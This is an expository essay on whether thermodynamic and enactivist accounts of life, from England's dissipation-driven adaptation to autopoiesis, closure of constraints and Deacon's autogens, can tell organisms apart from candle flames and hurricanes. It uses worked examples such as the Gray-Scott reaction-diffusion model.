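In early public statements, England linked the theory closely to the origin of life. Scientific American quoted him as saying that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". His technical work has been more cautious. In the 2013 article, he notes that physics alone does not determine what counts as a copy of something. An observer has to decide which arrangements of atoms to call a bacterium before anyone can count bacteria. England has since written an essay for Nautilus, *Why Physics Can’t Tell Us What Life Is*, whose subheading states that first principles cannot explain life's origin.

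In coverage of the two simulations quoted by New Savanna (2017), the astrobiologist Sara Walker described England's thesis as "necessary but not sufficient" for explaining life. She and others think the way organisms process information is what distinguishes them.

The question about mind depends a lot on what "adaptation" means in this theory. When we say that a bacterium adapts to a new food, we usually mean that it changes in a way that helps it survive. Perunov and colleagues wanted a definition that did not require deciding where one organism ends and another begins. In their sense, matter is better adapted when it has been through arrangements that reliably absorb and dissipate energy from a particular drive. They stress that the argument makes no reference to replication or natural selection, and it makes none to survival either.

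Dissipation-driven adaptation can break a structure as well as help it last. The best case for reading the theory as an account of how goals begin comes from the resonating structures that Kachman and colleagues found. These lasted longer because they absorbed energy, so absorbing energy might seem good for them, as sunlight is good for a plant. In that case the two senses would overlap. But the same mechanism also produces the broken goblet. The glass absorbs energy at its natural frequency, passes over a barrier and cannot go back, so the pieces are as much a product of dissipation-driven adaptation as a stable resonating structure would be. If adaptation were for the sake of the glass, breaking would have to count as a failure, but nothing in the theory makes it one.

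England's "adaptation" therefore means a system's fit to the external energy source that drives it. A system can have this fit without doing anything for its own sake, and a system that does maintain itself may have to avoid the energy that would change it most. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo uses the similar word "adaptivity" for this kind of self-maintenance, in which a system acts to stay within the conditions it needs to continue existing.

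## Does precariousness exclude flames and hurricanes?

England's goblet can break, but it does nothing to stay whole, whereas an organism dies if it stops feeding and repairing itself. Enactivists, who think cognition arises from the way living bodies sustain themselves, call this precariousness. A system is precarious if it would cease to exist if its own activity stopped or was disrupted enough. Enactivists treat precariousness as the source of an organism's interests, since nothing can go well or badly for something that would last no matter what it did. If flames and hurricanes were not precarious, that would be the difference between them and organisms.

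### Jonas on atoms and organisms

Hans Jonas draws the contrast behind this idea in wartime letters to his wife, published as *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*. He asks what makes a thing the same thing from one moment to the next. A particle of matter stays the same particle because a continuous path through space and time connects its earlier and later positions. The particle does nothing to maintain its identity, and its duration is "mere continuance". A living thing, by contrast, remains itself only by constantly exchanging its matter with its surroundings. Jonas calls its identity "its own incessant production", and when that production stops, only ordinary matter remains.

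Jonas concluded that life brings into the world a kind of freedom "alien to the suns, planets, and atoms". An organism always needs some matter, but no particular piece of it.

A candle flame also keeps its form while its matter changes, so this part of the contrast groups it with organisms. But Jonas adds two requirements. An organism must actively draw in material and build itself from it, rather than let the material pass through. It must also have a centre, a limit, and various parts that each help produce it, as the nucleus, protoplasm and membrane do in a simple cell. The flame arguably meets the first requirement, since it draws in its own wax and air. It does worse on the second, since it has little resembling a division of labour. However, later writers mostly took up the contrast between enduring and having to act, and covered Jonas's other requirements under separate conditions.

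### The enactivist definition

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, turned the idea into something a scientist could check. The scientist disrupts one process at a time and watches the others. She draws an arrow from process A to process B only if disrupting A makes B stop, not if it merely changes B. For example, changing a thermostat's setting alters how a room's temperature is regulated, but unplugging the air conditioner ends the regulation, so only the second effect counts.

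Di Paolo and Thompson call a network of processes operationally closed when each process depends on at least one other process in the network and at least one other depends on it. In a cell, the membrane keeps catalysts from drifting away, which lets metabolic reactions run, and those reactions supply what is needed to repair the membrane. An operationally closed network still depends on the outside world, as plants depend on the Sun.

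Closure can be trivial, however. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares, each of which changes according to the state of its neighbours. Once the grid has settled down, every square stays as it is because its neighbours do, so the dependencies form a closed network in which nothing is at risk. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add that the network must be precarious, meaning that each process in it must stop or run down without the network's support, whatever outside support it has. They admit that all material processes stop eventually, so a precarious process must stop because it has lost the network's support.

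A candle flame is clearly precarious under this procedure. When a draught puts it out, every step of its cycle stops, although the wax, wick and air are all still there. The flame is also operationally closed.

A hurricane is a slightly harder case. Water evaporates from a tropical sea even in a light breeze, so some evaporation would continue without the storm, but not the much faster evaporation that feeds the eyewall. Whether every process in the storm is precarious therefore depends on how finely we describe the processes, and Di Paolo and Thompson leave that choice to the observer.

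*Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) gives a stricter version of the definition, in which the whole system cannot exist if any one enabling relation fails. This seems too strict for organisms, since a person can live with one kidney. Di Paolo and Thompson's own version allows this redundancy, because a process may have several supports, only some of them necessary.

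Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, examine precariousness more formally. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with a pattern called a glider in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that are each either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. The glider consists of five live squares, and every four steps the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal.

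The glider is easy to destroy. In one of its phases, three of its live squares form a row, and killing the middle one leaves two live squares after one step and none after two. But nothing that happens to the glider can damage the grid or the rules. Beer and Di Paolo argue that each type of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent and so fall apart without upkeep. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, works out the limits of the glider's survival from its own organisation, whereas most earlier work set such limits from outside.

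Their distinction helps explain why Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that a conventional computer model could capture precariousness in full. A programmer can make a simulated part decay, but the rule that makes it decay needs no upkeep within the simulation. Flames and hurricanes have no part that is exempt from upkeep in this way, so the doubt does not apply to them.

### Virgo's argument about hurricanes

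In *Thermodynamics and the structure of living systems*, Nathaniel Virgo (2011) accepts that organisms are precarious but denies that this sets them apart from non-living systems. Virgo connects precariousness with individuation, in which a system's own processes mark it off in space. Virgo describes organisms as individuated, precarious dissipative structures and gives the hurricane as a non-living example of the same kind.

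*Motility at the origin of life* describes a hurricane as dissipative, precarious and individuated. It is precarious because it can die out if it loses an important component, as happens when it passes over land. It is individuated because it causes its own localisation, without a container to hold it together.

Wind shear provides better evidence than landfall that hurricanes are precarious. Winds that change sharply with height can tear a hurricane apart over warm water, and the sea does not then produce a replacement until another disturbance comes along. The storm therefore needed its own organisation, as well as the warm sea, to keep going. Landfall shows only that a hurricane needs a supply of energy, just as a convection cell disappears when we turn off the heater.

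The same three tests give different results for other familiar things:

| System | Dissipative? | Precarious? | Individuated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Mostly: the wick fixes its position |
| Convection cell in a dish | Yes | Usually not | Partly: the dish sets the outer edge |
| Stone | No | No | No |

A flame's own activity produces its shape. In orbit, where hot gas does not rise, a candle flame is almost spherical. But a candle maker chose where to put the wick, and the flame cannot leave it, so a hurricane meets this test more clearly.

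If we stir a heated layer of liquid until its convection cells are gone, new ones usually form as long as the heater stays on, so cells can form without any already being there. The cells are also only partly individuated, because sinking liquid separates each cell from the next but the pattern spreads until it reaches the walls.

A stone has a sharper boundary than any hurricane, but past events formed that boundary, and the stone needs no activity to maintain it. A stone can break, so it is fragile in the everyday sense, but it is not precarious because it has no activity of its own to interrupt.

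Virgo takes the result as a reason to change enactivism rather than abandon it. In *Enactivism and the Origins of Life*, Virgo describes life as an extreme example of a class of phenomena common in the physical world, so the origin of life becomes a question of how physical systems grow more complex and precarious. Virgo's *Towards an enactive origin of life* proposes treating dissipative structures as "model organisms", the biologist's term for species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about others. This is a sensible way to study life, but it gives up on using precariousness to distinguish a bacterium from a storm.

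Other enactivists would rather refine the condition. *Pregnant Agencies* grants that all systems far from equilibrium tend to decay, but argues that organisms are precarious in a special way because their self-production conflicts with their self-distinction. A cell must take in matter and energy to produce itself, and would starve if it sealed itself off completely, but it must also stay distinct from its surroundings, and would dissolve if it let everything in.

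A hurricane faces a similar conflict. It needs inflowing air for its moisture, yet dry air that reaches the core weakens it. The hurricane seems to have no means of dealing with this conflict, whereas *Pregnant Agencies* stresses that organisms must continually act to resolve theirs. Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, likewise finds inherent value where an individual actively adapts instead of passively disintegrating. Both accounts exclude the storm by requiring active regulation, since precariousness alone would not exclude it.

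*Life as Plasmas* (2026) draws on Bickhard's work to reach much the same position. It derives norms from thermodynamic precariousness, but to separate bacteria from flames it relies on Bickhard's extra condition that a system can switch between ways of staying in existence.

### The simplest model of a precarious individual

Hurricanes are hard to experiment on. Virgo and his colleagues therefore use a much simpler system, the Gray-Scott model, which describes two chemicals on a flat surface. In the main reaction, two molecules of B meet one molecule of A and turn it into a third B:

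A + 2B → 3B

A is the food, and B is a catalyst for its own production. B also decays into an inert product that leaves the system:

B → P

Fresh A enters everywhere from a surrounding solution. If a and b are the concentrations of A and B at some point on the surface, they change over time according to

∂a/∂t = D_A∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D_B∇²b + ab² − kb

The first term in each equation is diffusion. D_A and D_B measure how fast the chemicals spread, and the ∇² factor is positive where a chemical's concentration is lower than in the immediate surroundings, so more of it flows in than out. The term ab² is the rate of the main reaction, which removes A and adds B. The b is squared because the reaction needs two molecules of B. The feeding term, r(1 − a), is largest where A has run low, and kb is the rate at which B decays.

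For certain values of r and k, the surface develops spots of concentrated B. Near the centre of a spot, the reaction makes B faster than B decays. The surplus spreads outwards and decays where B is too sparse to replace itself. A spot stays steady when these processes balance, even though its molecules are continually replaced.

A numerical example with k = 0.1 and r = 0.035 shows why this works only if the spot already exists. On a surface full of food (a = 1) with only a trace of B (b = 0.01), the reaction makes B at a rate of 0.0001, but B decays at 0.001, ten times as fast, so the trace disappears. At a point inside a spot, with b = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the reaction makes B at a rate of 0.045 and B decays at only 0.03, leaving a surplus to spread outwards.

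At that point the reaction also uses up food at a rate of 0.045, while the surrounding solution supplies only 0.0175. The rest diffuses in from the area around the spot, where there is little B to consume it. The spot collects food from a larger area than it occupies because it stays concentrated.

The same quantity of B could not survive if we spread it evenly. Diffusion would then make no difference, and a steady state would require ab = k and r(1 − a) = kb. Combining these gives

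a(1 − a) = k²/r

The left-hand side is at most one quarter, so an even layer of B can last only if r is at least 4k². With k at 0.1, r must be at least 0.04, but here it is only 0.035. Simulated spots nevertheless persist at about these settings.

A spot can exist in conditions that could not have produced it. Someone might add a large enough dose of B in one place, or the food supply might at first be rich enough for B to cover the surface and break up into spots. Once a spot exists, it keeps its own centre rich in B, and it may survive after the conditions that produced it have gone. In some of Virgo's simulations, a limited food supply leads B to separate into individuals. The limit acts as negative feedback, because more B leaves less food for each part of it. Virgo suggests that something similar may have divided early living matter into distinct organisms.

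*Motility at the origin of life* treats a spot's persistence outside the conditions in which it can form as a strong sign of autonomy, because it indicates that the spot actively reproduces the conditions it needs. But a candle flame passes this test. A candle does not catch fire by itself at room temperature, yet once lit it burns for hours. A hurricane can also survive for a time over water too cool for a new one to form.

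The spot's lack of a membrane does not disqualify it either. Its edge is fuzzy, but at the chemical level it is also unclear exactly when a molecule of food becomes part of an animal. Some spots move along chemical gradients, although their makers do not consider them alive.

### Two ways of depending on activity

So far, the term "precariousness" has covered both things that remain when their activity stops, and can start again later, and things that fall apart when it stops. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, separates these cases by comparing a living cell with the Electricity Control Centre of Britain's National Grid.

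The control centre, outside Reading, monitors millions of sensors and balances the supply of electricity against demand. When demand jumps, it can instruct a power station in Snowdonia to release water stored near the top of a mountain. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to prevent a blackout, it would stop operating once its backup generators stopped. It therefore depends on its own success, and Nave quotes an engineer who finds it in some respects closer to an organism than to a machine.

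Nave disagrees, because activity in the control centre sustains only further activity, whereas activity in a cell also sustains the cell's existence. The centre's silicon transistors and copper wires do not disintegrate in a power cut, and the centre can carry on as before when the electricity returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and the metabolism they make possible has to repair and replace them. Without a supply of energy and matter, the cell's structure breaks down for good.

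Silicon and copper also decay, but switching off a computer does not make its chips decay faster and may make them last longer. A cell, by contrast, decays because its activity stops. Nave's stricter condition therefore excludes the control centre. It also casts doubt on another of Virgo's examples, the sand dune. Wind builds and moves a dune, but in calm weather the dune stays where it is.

When a hurricane's circulation stops, its eyewall, low pressure and warm core disappear too, and the same storm cannot be restarted. A flame is gone within a second or so of being blown out. Its hot gas disperses, and the reactive molecular fragments that sustained the burning combine into more stable molecules. If anything, flames depend on their activity more strictly than cells do, since much of a dead cell's protein may last for days.

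One could object that a candle works just like the control centre, since the wax and wick survive when the flame goes out and a match can relight it. Whether the candle then fails Nave's test depends on what we count as the system. The candle as a whole fails. The flame passes, but we should then compare it with the currents in the control centre rather than the wires, and the currents also vanish in a power cut. A hurricane is less open to this objection because it leaves behind air and seawater, which were there before it, and no machinery that could be restarted.

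Nave might still put the hurricane with the control centre, since she puts the planet's water cycle there. The hurricane and the water cycle both consist of mutually dependent processes in materials that survive when the processes stop. The water vapour in a storm, for example, is still water vapour after the storm ends. But the atoms in a cell also survive when the cell dies. To say that the cell has lost its parts and the hurricane has not, we have to count enzymes as parts of the cell but not count the eyewall as part of the storm. According to *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, Nave's later work counts even the voltage across a cell's membrane as a precarious structure, and that voltage is an arrangement of charges maintained by the flow of energy. It is hard to see why the pressure difference that holds a hurricane together should not count as well.

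Some living things also pose a problem for Nave's condition. Clinics freeze human embryos, which stops nearly all their activity, and thaw them years later to develop normally. Dried seeds can stay dormant even longer. A defender of the condition can reply that cold and dryness only slow the decay that would otherwise follow, and that metabolism did produce the embryo's parts. Even so, a frozen embryo can survive without its activity for far longer than a hurricane can.

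The reply about where the embryo's parts came from introduces a different condition, since a cell makes its own enzymes, whereas a storm gathers air and water that already exist. Nave herself concludes that precarious processes in a closed network are not enough for a system to have its own existence as a goal. She turns to closure of constraints, an organisation in which the structures that direct a system's flows also maintain one another.

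## Does self-production exclude flames and hurricanes?

Many theorists think that organisms differ from other dissipative structures because they produce themselves in some way, as when a cell makes its own enzymes, but they disagree about what self-production involves. Some require a network of reactions that makes its own parts and its own boundary. Others require that the structures directing a system's flows maintain one another, or that its processes limit one another.

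### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components must keep regenerating the network and set it apart as a unit in space.

Maturana and Varela's minimal example is the cell, whose enzymes and membrane maintain each other.

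A hurricane seems to fail the criterion of self-production, because it makes hardly any new molecules. It moves air and water vapour and condenses some of the vapour into droplets. We could instead count the updraughts and clouds it produces as its components. But Maturana and Varela modelled autopoiesis on the chemistry of cells, and if every current counted as a component, a great many flows would be self-producing.

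A flame does better. It burns by means of radicals, which are highly reactive fragments of molecules, and burning produces more of them. In a hydrogen flame, the simplest case, one free hydrogen atom can start a series of reactions that add up to

H + O₂ + 3H₂ → 3H + 2H₂O

In a hydrogen flame, one free hydrogen atom enters a series of reactions that produces three, and each of these can start the series again. Candle wax burns through a much longer series of reactions, but radicals, such as free hydrogen atoms, multiply in a similar way. The flame therefore makes some of the components that keep it going.

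A candle flame does not build a boundary out of the substances it produces. Its edge is roughly where wax vapour spreading out from the wick meets oxygen spreading in from the air, and nothing there holds the flame together as a membrane holds a cell together.

### Is the boundary an arbitrary requirement?

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, asks why a missing boundary should matter. The example is an autocatalytic set of three catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction without being used up. A speeds up B's production, B speeds up C's, and C speeds up A's. The set produces and regenerates itself, so it has everything that autopoiesis requires except the boundary.

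Maturana and Varela considered autocatalytic reactions in a container and excluded them, arguing that the container determines where the reactions take place and exists independently of them. García-Valdecasas responds with Varela's own later view that a definition of life should concern processes, not materials. If a wall is just one of the materials, it is "somewhat arbitrary" to exclude autocatalytic reactions because they lack one.

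This objection seems too strong for chemicals in a flask. The catalysts spread through the liquid, and if we pour half of it into a second flask, it is hard to say whether there are now two sets of catalysts or still one. A boundary settles the question, so it does more than add another material.

Maturana and Varela's point about containers does not exclude a flame, though, because a flame has no container. Its own heat and the air it draws in keep the burning in one place. If an autopoietic system only has to mark itself off by its own activity, a flame mostly qualifies. If it has to build a physical barrier, a flame fails, but then we need a reason why barriers matter. The best reason is probably that a membrane is selective, letting sugar in and keeping enzymes from leaking out, while anything that drifts towards a flame can enter it. In that case, the boundary matters because it helps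 the cell regulate itself.

García-Valdecasas argues that autopoiesis fails to explain purpose, not that autocatalytic sets are alive. On this argument, nothing in an autocatalytic set benefits from the reactions, because each new molecule of A is a different molecule from the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction. Maturana and Varela originally called autopoietic systems "purposeless", so they would have said there was no purpose to explain. Varela later changed his mind, and in an article published in 2002, after his death, he and Andreas Weber attributed intrinsic purposes to living things.

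### The work-constraint cycle

Another account of self-production starts with engines. When petrol burns in the open, its energy spreads in all directions as heat. In an engine, the cylinder walls let the hot gas expand in only one direction, so it pushes the piston and does work. The cylinder is a constraint, a structure that channels a flow without being used up on the timescale of that flow.

It also takes work to make a cylinder. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) sums up the relationship as "No Constraints, No Work. No Work, No Constraints". A factory makes a car's cylinders, but a cell rebuilds its own constraints with some of the work they make possible. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman called this the work-constraint cycle in 2000.

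Kauffman's cycle leaves open how the constraints in a system relate to one another. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, supply this part. They call something a constraint on a process, over a given length of time, if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently because of it.
2. The features that make this difference are the same at the end of the process as at the beginning.

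An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction, and although it changes shape while bound to a molecule, it returns to its original shape afterwards. Blood vessels also qualify, because they direct oxygen to the body's cells and keep their structure while doing so. The sugar that a cell breaks down for energy does not qualify, because the process uses it up.

Enzymes and blood vessels wear out over longer periods, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels the process that makes or repairs the first. Montévil and Mossio define closure as an organisation in which each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set and helps to maintain at least one other. The set must also not be divisible into two sets that are each closed.

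Here is a much simplified cell, in which each arrow means "helps to maintain":

ribosomes → enzymes → membrane → ribosomes

A cell's ribosomes assemble proteins, including enzymes. The enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the ingredients for new ribosomes. If the cell lives in a water pipe, the pipe also constrains what happens to it, but the cell does nothing to maintain the pipe, so the pipe is outside the closed set.

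*Life as Plasmas* describes closure as the step from a flame to a cell. Bich (2024) likewise presents the theory of living organisation as moving from autopoiesis to closure of constraints.

### Why the water cycle does not count

The water cycle looks like a counterexample. Water evaporates from the sea and forms clouds, clouds produce rain, and rivers carry the rain back to the sea. Each stage depends on the others. The philosopher Georg Toepfer has argued that such cycles belong among systems with purposes.

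Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, reply that the water cycle is a closed loop of processes, not of constraints. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another. The slope of the ground is a constraint because it channels the water, but the water cycle does not produce the ground. Rivers do carve their beds, but water would still circulate even if they did not.

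*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) groups candles, tornadoes and convection cells with the water cycle, as systems that close processes but do not necessarily close constraints.

The reply is convincing for the water cycle but less so for a hurricane. Mossio and Bich ask whether a cycle would exist without its effects on its own conditions. Water would still evaporate, fall and run back to the sea even if rivers could not carve the ground. But a hurricane would die out if its winds did not increase evaporation, so it depends on its own effects.

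### One constraint or many?

In a separate argument, Mossio and Bich suggest that a dissipative structure such as a convection cell, flame or hurricane produces at most one large-scale constraint, the pattern itself, which helps maintain the conditions it needs. An organism has many constraints, and none can maintain itself alone. For example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart needs. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) had similarly described organisms as "differentiated" as well as self-maintaining.

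Some physicists deny that dissipative structures constrain themselves, holding that outside conditions are enough to determine what the structures do. This is plausible for convection cells, since the heater and the dish largely determine whether cells form, but less plausible for hurricanes and flames, since the outside conditions that would sustain them are often present when there is no hurricane or flame.

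We can check the claim about a single constraint by going through the parts of a candle and a hurricane:

| Part | What it channels | Does it last through the process? | What maintains it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle: wick | Liquid wax rising to the flame | Yes | The candle maker; the flame keeps it trimmed |
| Candle: rim of the melted pool | Liquid wax around the wick | Yes | The flame's heat and draught |
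| Candle: convection | Air reaching the flame | No | The flame's heat |
| Hurricane: warm core | Air flowing towards the centre | Yes | Heat released in the eyewall |
| Hurricane: eyewall | Moist air as it rises | Yes | Air drawn in by the low pressure |
| Hurricane: surface wind | Evaporation from the sea | No | The pressure difference |

The candle's convection and the hurricane's surface wind both have important effects, but they fail Montévil and Mossio's second condition, that a constraint must not lose energy or matter to the process it constrains unless the same process gives it back. The surface wind loses energy to friction while it increases evaporation. If nothing drove it, a wind of 50 metres per second in the lowest kilometre of air would lose half its speed in about three hours, roughly the time the air takes to cover the last 100 kilometres towards the centre. The storm keeps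 replacing the lost energy, but Montévil and Mossio specify that this is not enough to meet the condition.

### A candle's wick and melted pool

The melted wax in a candle is fuel and so not a constraint, but the solid rim that holds it might be one. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle, published in 1861, that rising air cools the outside of the candle, so the wax there stays solid and forms a cup. The flame therefore helps make the container for its own fuel.

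A candle maker supplies the wick, but the flame affects how much of it stands above the wax. A braided wick curls as it burns, which brings its tip to the edge of the flame, where there is enough oxygen to burn it away. Liquid wax protects the wick below the surface of the pool. As the candle gets shorter, the flame exposes new wick at the bottom and burns off old wick at the top, so the exposed length and the supply of fuel stay about the same.

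A candle's wick and rim seem to maintain each other, because the wick feeds the flame that shapes the rim, and the rim holds the pool of melted wax that protects the lower part of the wick. Critics of the theory have also argued that a candle flame can achieve closure if it is described in enough detail.

Montévil and Mossio can still exclude the candle, because they require direct dependence. The wick channels liquid wax, but that wax has to evaporate and burn before its heat can affect the rim, so the rim depends on the wick only indirectly. Montévil and Mossio use the same requirement to exclude a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but further steps come between the hunting and the upkeep of the group.

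Direct dependence is meant to capture how tightly organisms control their parts, but Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for its importance. Until someone does, the grounds for excluding the candle look rather weak.

### A hurricane's warm core and eyewall

The air in the middle of a hurricane is warmer, and therefore lighter, than the air around the storm. If it is 5 °C warmer on average up to a height of 16 kilometres, the pressure at the surface is about 40 millibars (4%) lower. This low pressure draws moist air into the eyewall, and the heat released there keeps the core warm. Air rises through the eyewall in about an hour, but the eyewall and the warm core usually last much longer.

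There is a good physical reason to count these two constraints, which appear to maintain each other, as one. Above the layer slowed by friction, a hurricane's temperatures and winds are in balance, so meteorologists who know how the winds weaken with height can calculate how much warmer the core must be than its surroundings. The eyewall is close to where the winds are strongest. The warm core and the ring of wind around it are therefore two aspects of a single rotating structure.

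An enzyme and a membrane are much more independent of each other than a hurricane's warm core and its winds. A biochemist can take an enzyme out of a cell and watch it work in a test tube, but no one could remove the warm core and leave the winds unchanged. Mossio and Bich's description therefore fits the hurricane quite well. It fits the candle less well, because the wick and the rim are separate objects.

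A hurricane may have a purpose even if it has only one constraint. Mossio and Bich think a system has an intrinsic purpose if its activity helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. They concede that dissipative structures have such a purpose too if they constrain themselves. But these structures lack an organisation of parts with different functions. A hurricane's purpose would be to keep going, but its eyewall would not have the function of keeping it going in the way that a heart has the function of pumping blood.

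This is a large concession for anyone who hopes to use closure to rule out minds in storms. Many defenders of life-mind continuity care about self-production because they think it gives organisms goals, and on this account a storm might have a goal too.

### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas sees the concession as a sign that theories of closure have not drawn a clear line. More fundamentally, García-Valdecasas objects that these theories do not identify a beneficiary. A process has a purpose only if it happens for the good of something, and a network of constraints that maintain one another might still have no good of its own.

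Showing that an effect depends on a part does not show that the part exists for the sake of that effect. Blood circulation and heart attacks both require a heart, for example, but hearts do not exist for the sake of heart attacks.

Mossio and his colleagues have a fairly good answer to this example. Circulation helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, while a heart attack does the opposite, so only circulation counts as a function. They have more trouble explaining why maintenance is good for the system and not merely something that happens to it. Someone who doubts that a hurricane benefits from its winds could ask why a bacterium benefits from its enzymes, if the only difference is the number of constraints.

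García-Valdecasas also argues that a collection of constraints becomes an individual only if something else holds it together. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory is meant to explain what that is.

### Teleodynamics and the autogen

Deacon's theory, which he calls "teleodynamics", starts from the idea that ordinary self-organising processes undermine themselves. A flame burns the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane removes heat from the sea beneath it. But in an organism, each process supplies conditions that another needs and also stops it from running to exhaustion. Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi distinguish "context-limited" dissipation, which stops only when outside conditions stop it, from "self-limiting" dissipation.

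Deacon's model of the simplest such system is the autogen, a hypothetical structure resembling a virus that does not need a host. It combines two processes:

1. Two or more catalysts help to produce one another. On their own, they would use up the available ingredients and drift apart.
2. A by-product of these reactions assembles itself into a shell, as the proteins of a virus do. On its own, this would stop once there were no more shell molecules nearby.

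Shell molecules are most plentiful where the catalysts are working fastest, so a shell is likely to form around the catalysts. Once it closes, no more ingredients can get in and the reactions stop. But the shell also keeps the catalysts together. If something breaks it open where there are more ingredients, the reactions start again and produce a new shell. If the catalysts have spread far enough, they may produce two shells, in which case the autogen has reproduced.

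In *Exploring Constraint*, Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon simulated this process on a computer and compared it with the same two processes running unconnected. They explored the idea that the connection preserves order that each process would lose by itself.

García-Valdecasas holds that the mutual restraint makes the autogen an individual, and that its processes benefit the integrity of the whole. Candle flames and tornadoes have nothing comparable. But García-Valdecasas's objection to autocatalytic sets seems to apply to autogens too. A reassembled autogen may contain different catalysts from the original, and if two autogens form, it is unclear which of them benefited from the repair. If continuity of organisation is enough to settle this, it is unclear why a flame, which keeps its form as its molecules change, should not benefit from its own activity.

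A closed autogen is also inert. It dissipates no energy and may stay intact for a long time. If it counts as a self while closed, then a self does not need a continuing flow of energy. This is surprising for a theory that starts from the thermodynamics of life, although dormant seeds come close to the same condition.

### Do flames and storms run at the maximum rate?

García-Valdecasas assumes that self-organising systems produce entropy as fast as they can until they use up what drives them. No general law requires this, and convection at a fixed heating rate is a counterexample. The individual cases do not fit the assumption very well either.

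Engineers use whirlpools to reduce the flow through the outlets of some storm drains, which contain a chamber that makes the water spin when there is a lot of it. Whirlpools are a popular example, though, because people often suppose that they help a basin drain faster.

A candle also burns more slowly than its fuel allows. A 100-gram candle lasts about 17 hours, but the same wax would burn almost instantly as vapour mixed with air. Most of the slowing comes from the wick and the solid wax, although the flame contributes a little by trimming the wick.

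Hurricanes support Deacon better. Their winds stir up cold water, so a storm that stays in one place tends to weaken itself. But friction limits the wind long before the storm uses up the ocean's heat, and the Sun keeps warming the sea. Convection cells need not exhaust anything as long as the heating continues.

Organisms often exhaust their surroundings. Yeast in grape juice multiplies until it runs out of sugar or its own alcohol poisons it. So using up supplies does not by itself distinguish flames and storms from living things.

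A better version of the contrast concerns what the restraint achieves. The autogen's shell stops the reactions but preserves the ability to restart them, whereas friction limits a hurricane's wind without saving anything for later. Organisms also keep reserves. Some bacteria form spores when food runs out, and although people cannot shut down and restart in this way, we store fat for when we have nothing to eat. This version of teleodynamics excludes hurricanes without assuming anything about maximum rates. It also excludes flames, unless a candle's small pool of melted wax counts as a reserve.

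### Self-manufacture

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, say that candle flames, convection currents and hurricanes share important properties with organisms. For example, they temporarily reduce their own entropy at the expense of their surroundings, but they cannot manufacture themselves.

Self-production, as Jaeger and colleagues use the term, requires a free-living cell to make all its large molecules from outside matter, keep its internal conditions suitable for those molecules to work, and assemble them into a whole that can continue to do all this. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who distinguished the material that a process transforms from whatever transforms it. A cell takes in material from outside, but everything that transforms it comes from within the cell.

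They use the contrast to explain where goals come from. They argue that because a cell's organisation produces itself, the cell has at least one goal of its own, to go on existing.

They emphasise that every process in a cell needs the others, so none can start unless the others are already running. They credit the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr with calling this the "starting problem". This feature does not help to exclude flames, because candles and hurricanes also need something to start them, although the problem is much easier to solve for a candle than for a cell.

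Requiring a system to make large molecules excludes flames and hurricanes, but it also builds the chemistry of cells into the definition. Anyone who defends the requirement needs to explain why it matters whether a system makes proteins or only hydrogen atoms. One answer is that a protein can be defective, while a free hydrogen atom in a flame cannot. An enzyme needs the right shape to work, and a cell can make one with the wrong shape. As García-Valdecasas points out, a living process can fail and an injured organ can malfunction, whereas chemical reactions outside living things are neither correct nor incorrect. If having a mind involves being able to get things wrong, this difference is more relevant than the size of the molecules.

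### Differences of kind and degree

The results depend a lot on how strictly we interpret each condition:

| Condition | Candle flame | Hurricane | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis with a physical barrier | Excluded | Excluded | Kind |
| Autopoiesis with any self-made edge | Mostly passes | Excluded, if components are molecules | Degree |
| Closure of constraints | Excluded only if dependence must be direct | Excluded, if it is one structure | Kind in theory, less clear in practice |
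| Teleodynamics | Excluded | Excluded | Kind, if restraint must preserve the ability to restart |
| Self-manufacture | Excluded | Excluded | Kind |

Montévil and Mossio treat closure as all-or-nothing because it is a property of a whole network. A ring of constraints with one link missing is not closed, however many other links it has. A new kind of organisation could therefore appear quite suddenly during a gradual origin of life, when some chemical system acquired the last link.

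It may be hard to say when a system has achieved closure. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* counts all collectively autocatalytic systems as closed, including a set of peptides (short chains of amino acids). Mossio and Bich, by contrast, know of no clear non-living example of closure outside theory and computer models. *A Matter of Time* (2026) recommends that researchers report several kinds of evidence for closure instead of a single verdict.

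In *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks*, Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022) regard flames and convection cells as self-maintaining, like organisms, but much less resilient. They argue that life became more resilient by acquiring ways to correct disturbances, store resources and make the same thing by more than one route. A candle can do the first two to a small extent, since its flame burns away excess wick and it holds some melted wax in reserve, but it has only one way to obtain fuel.

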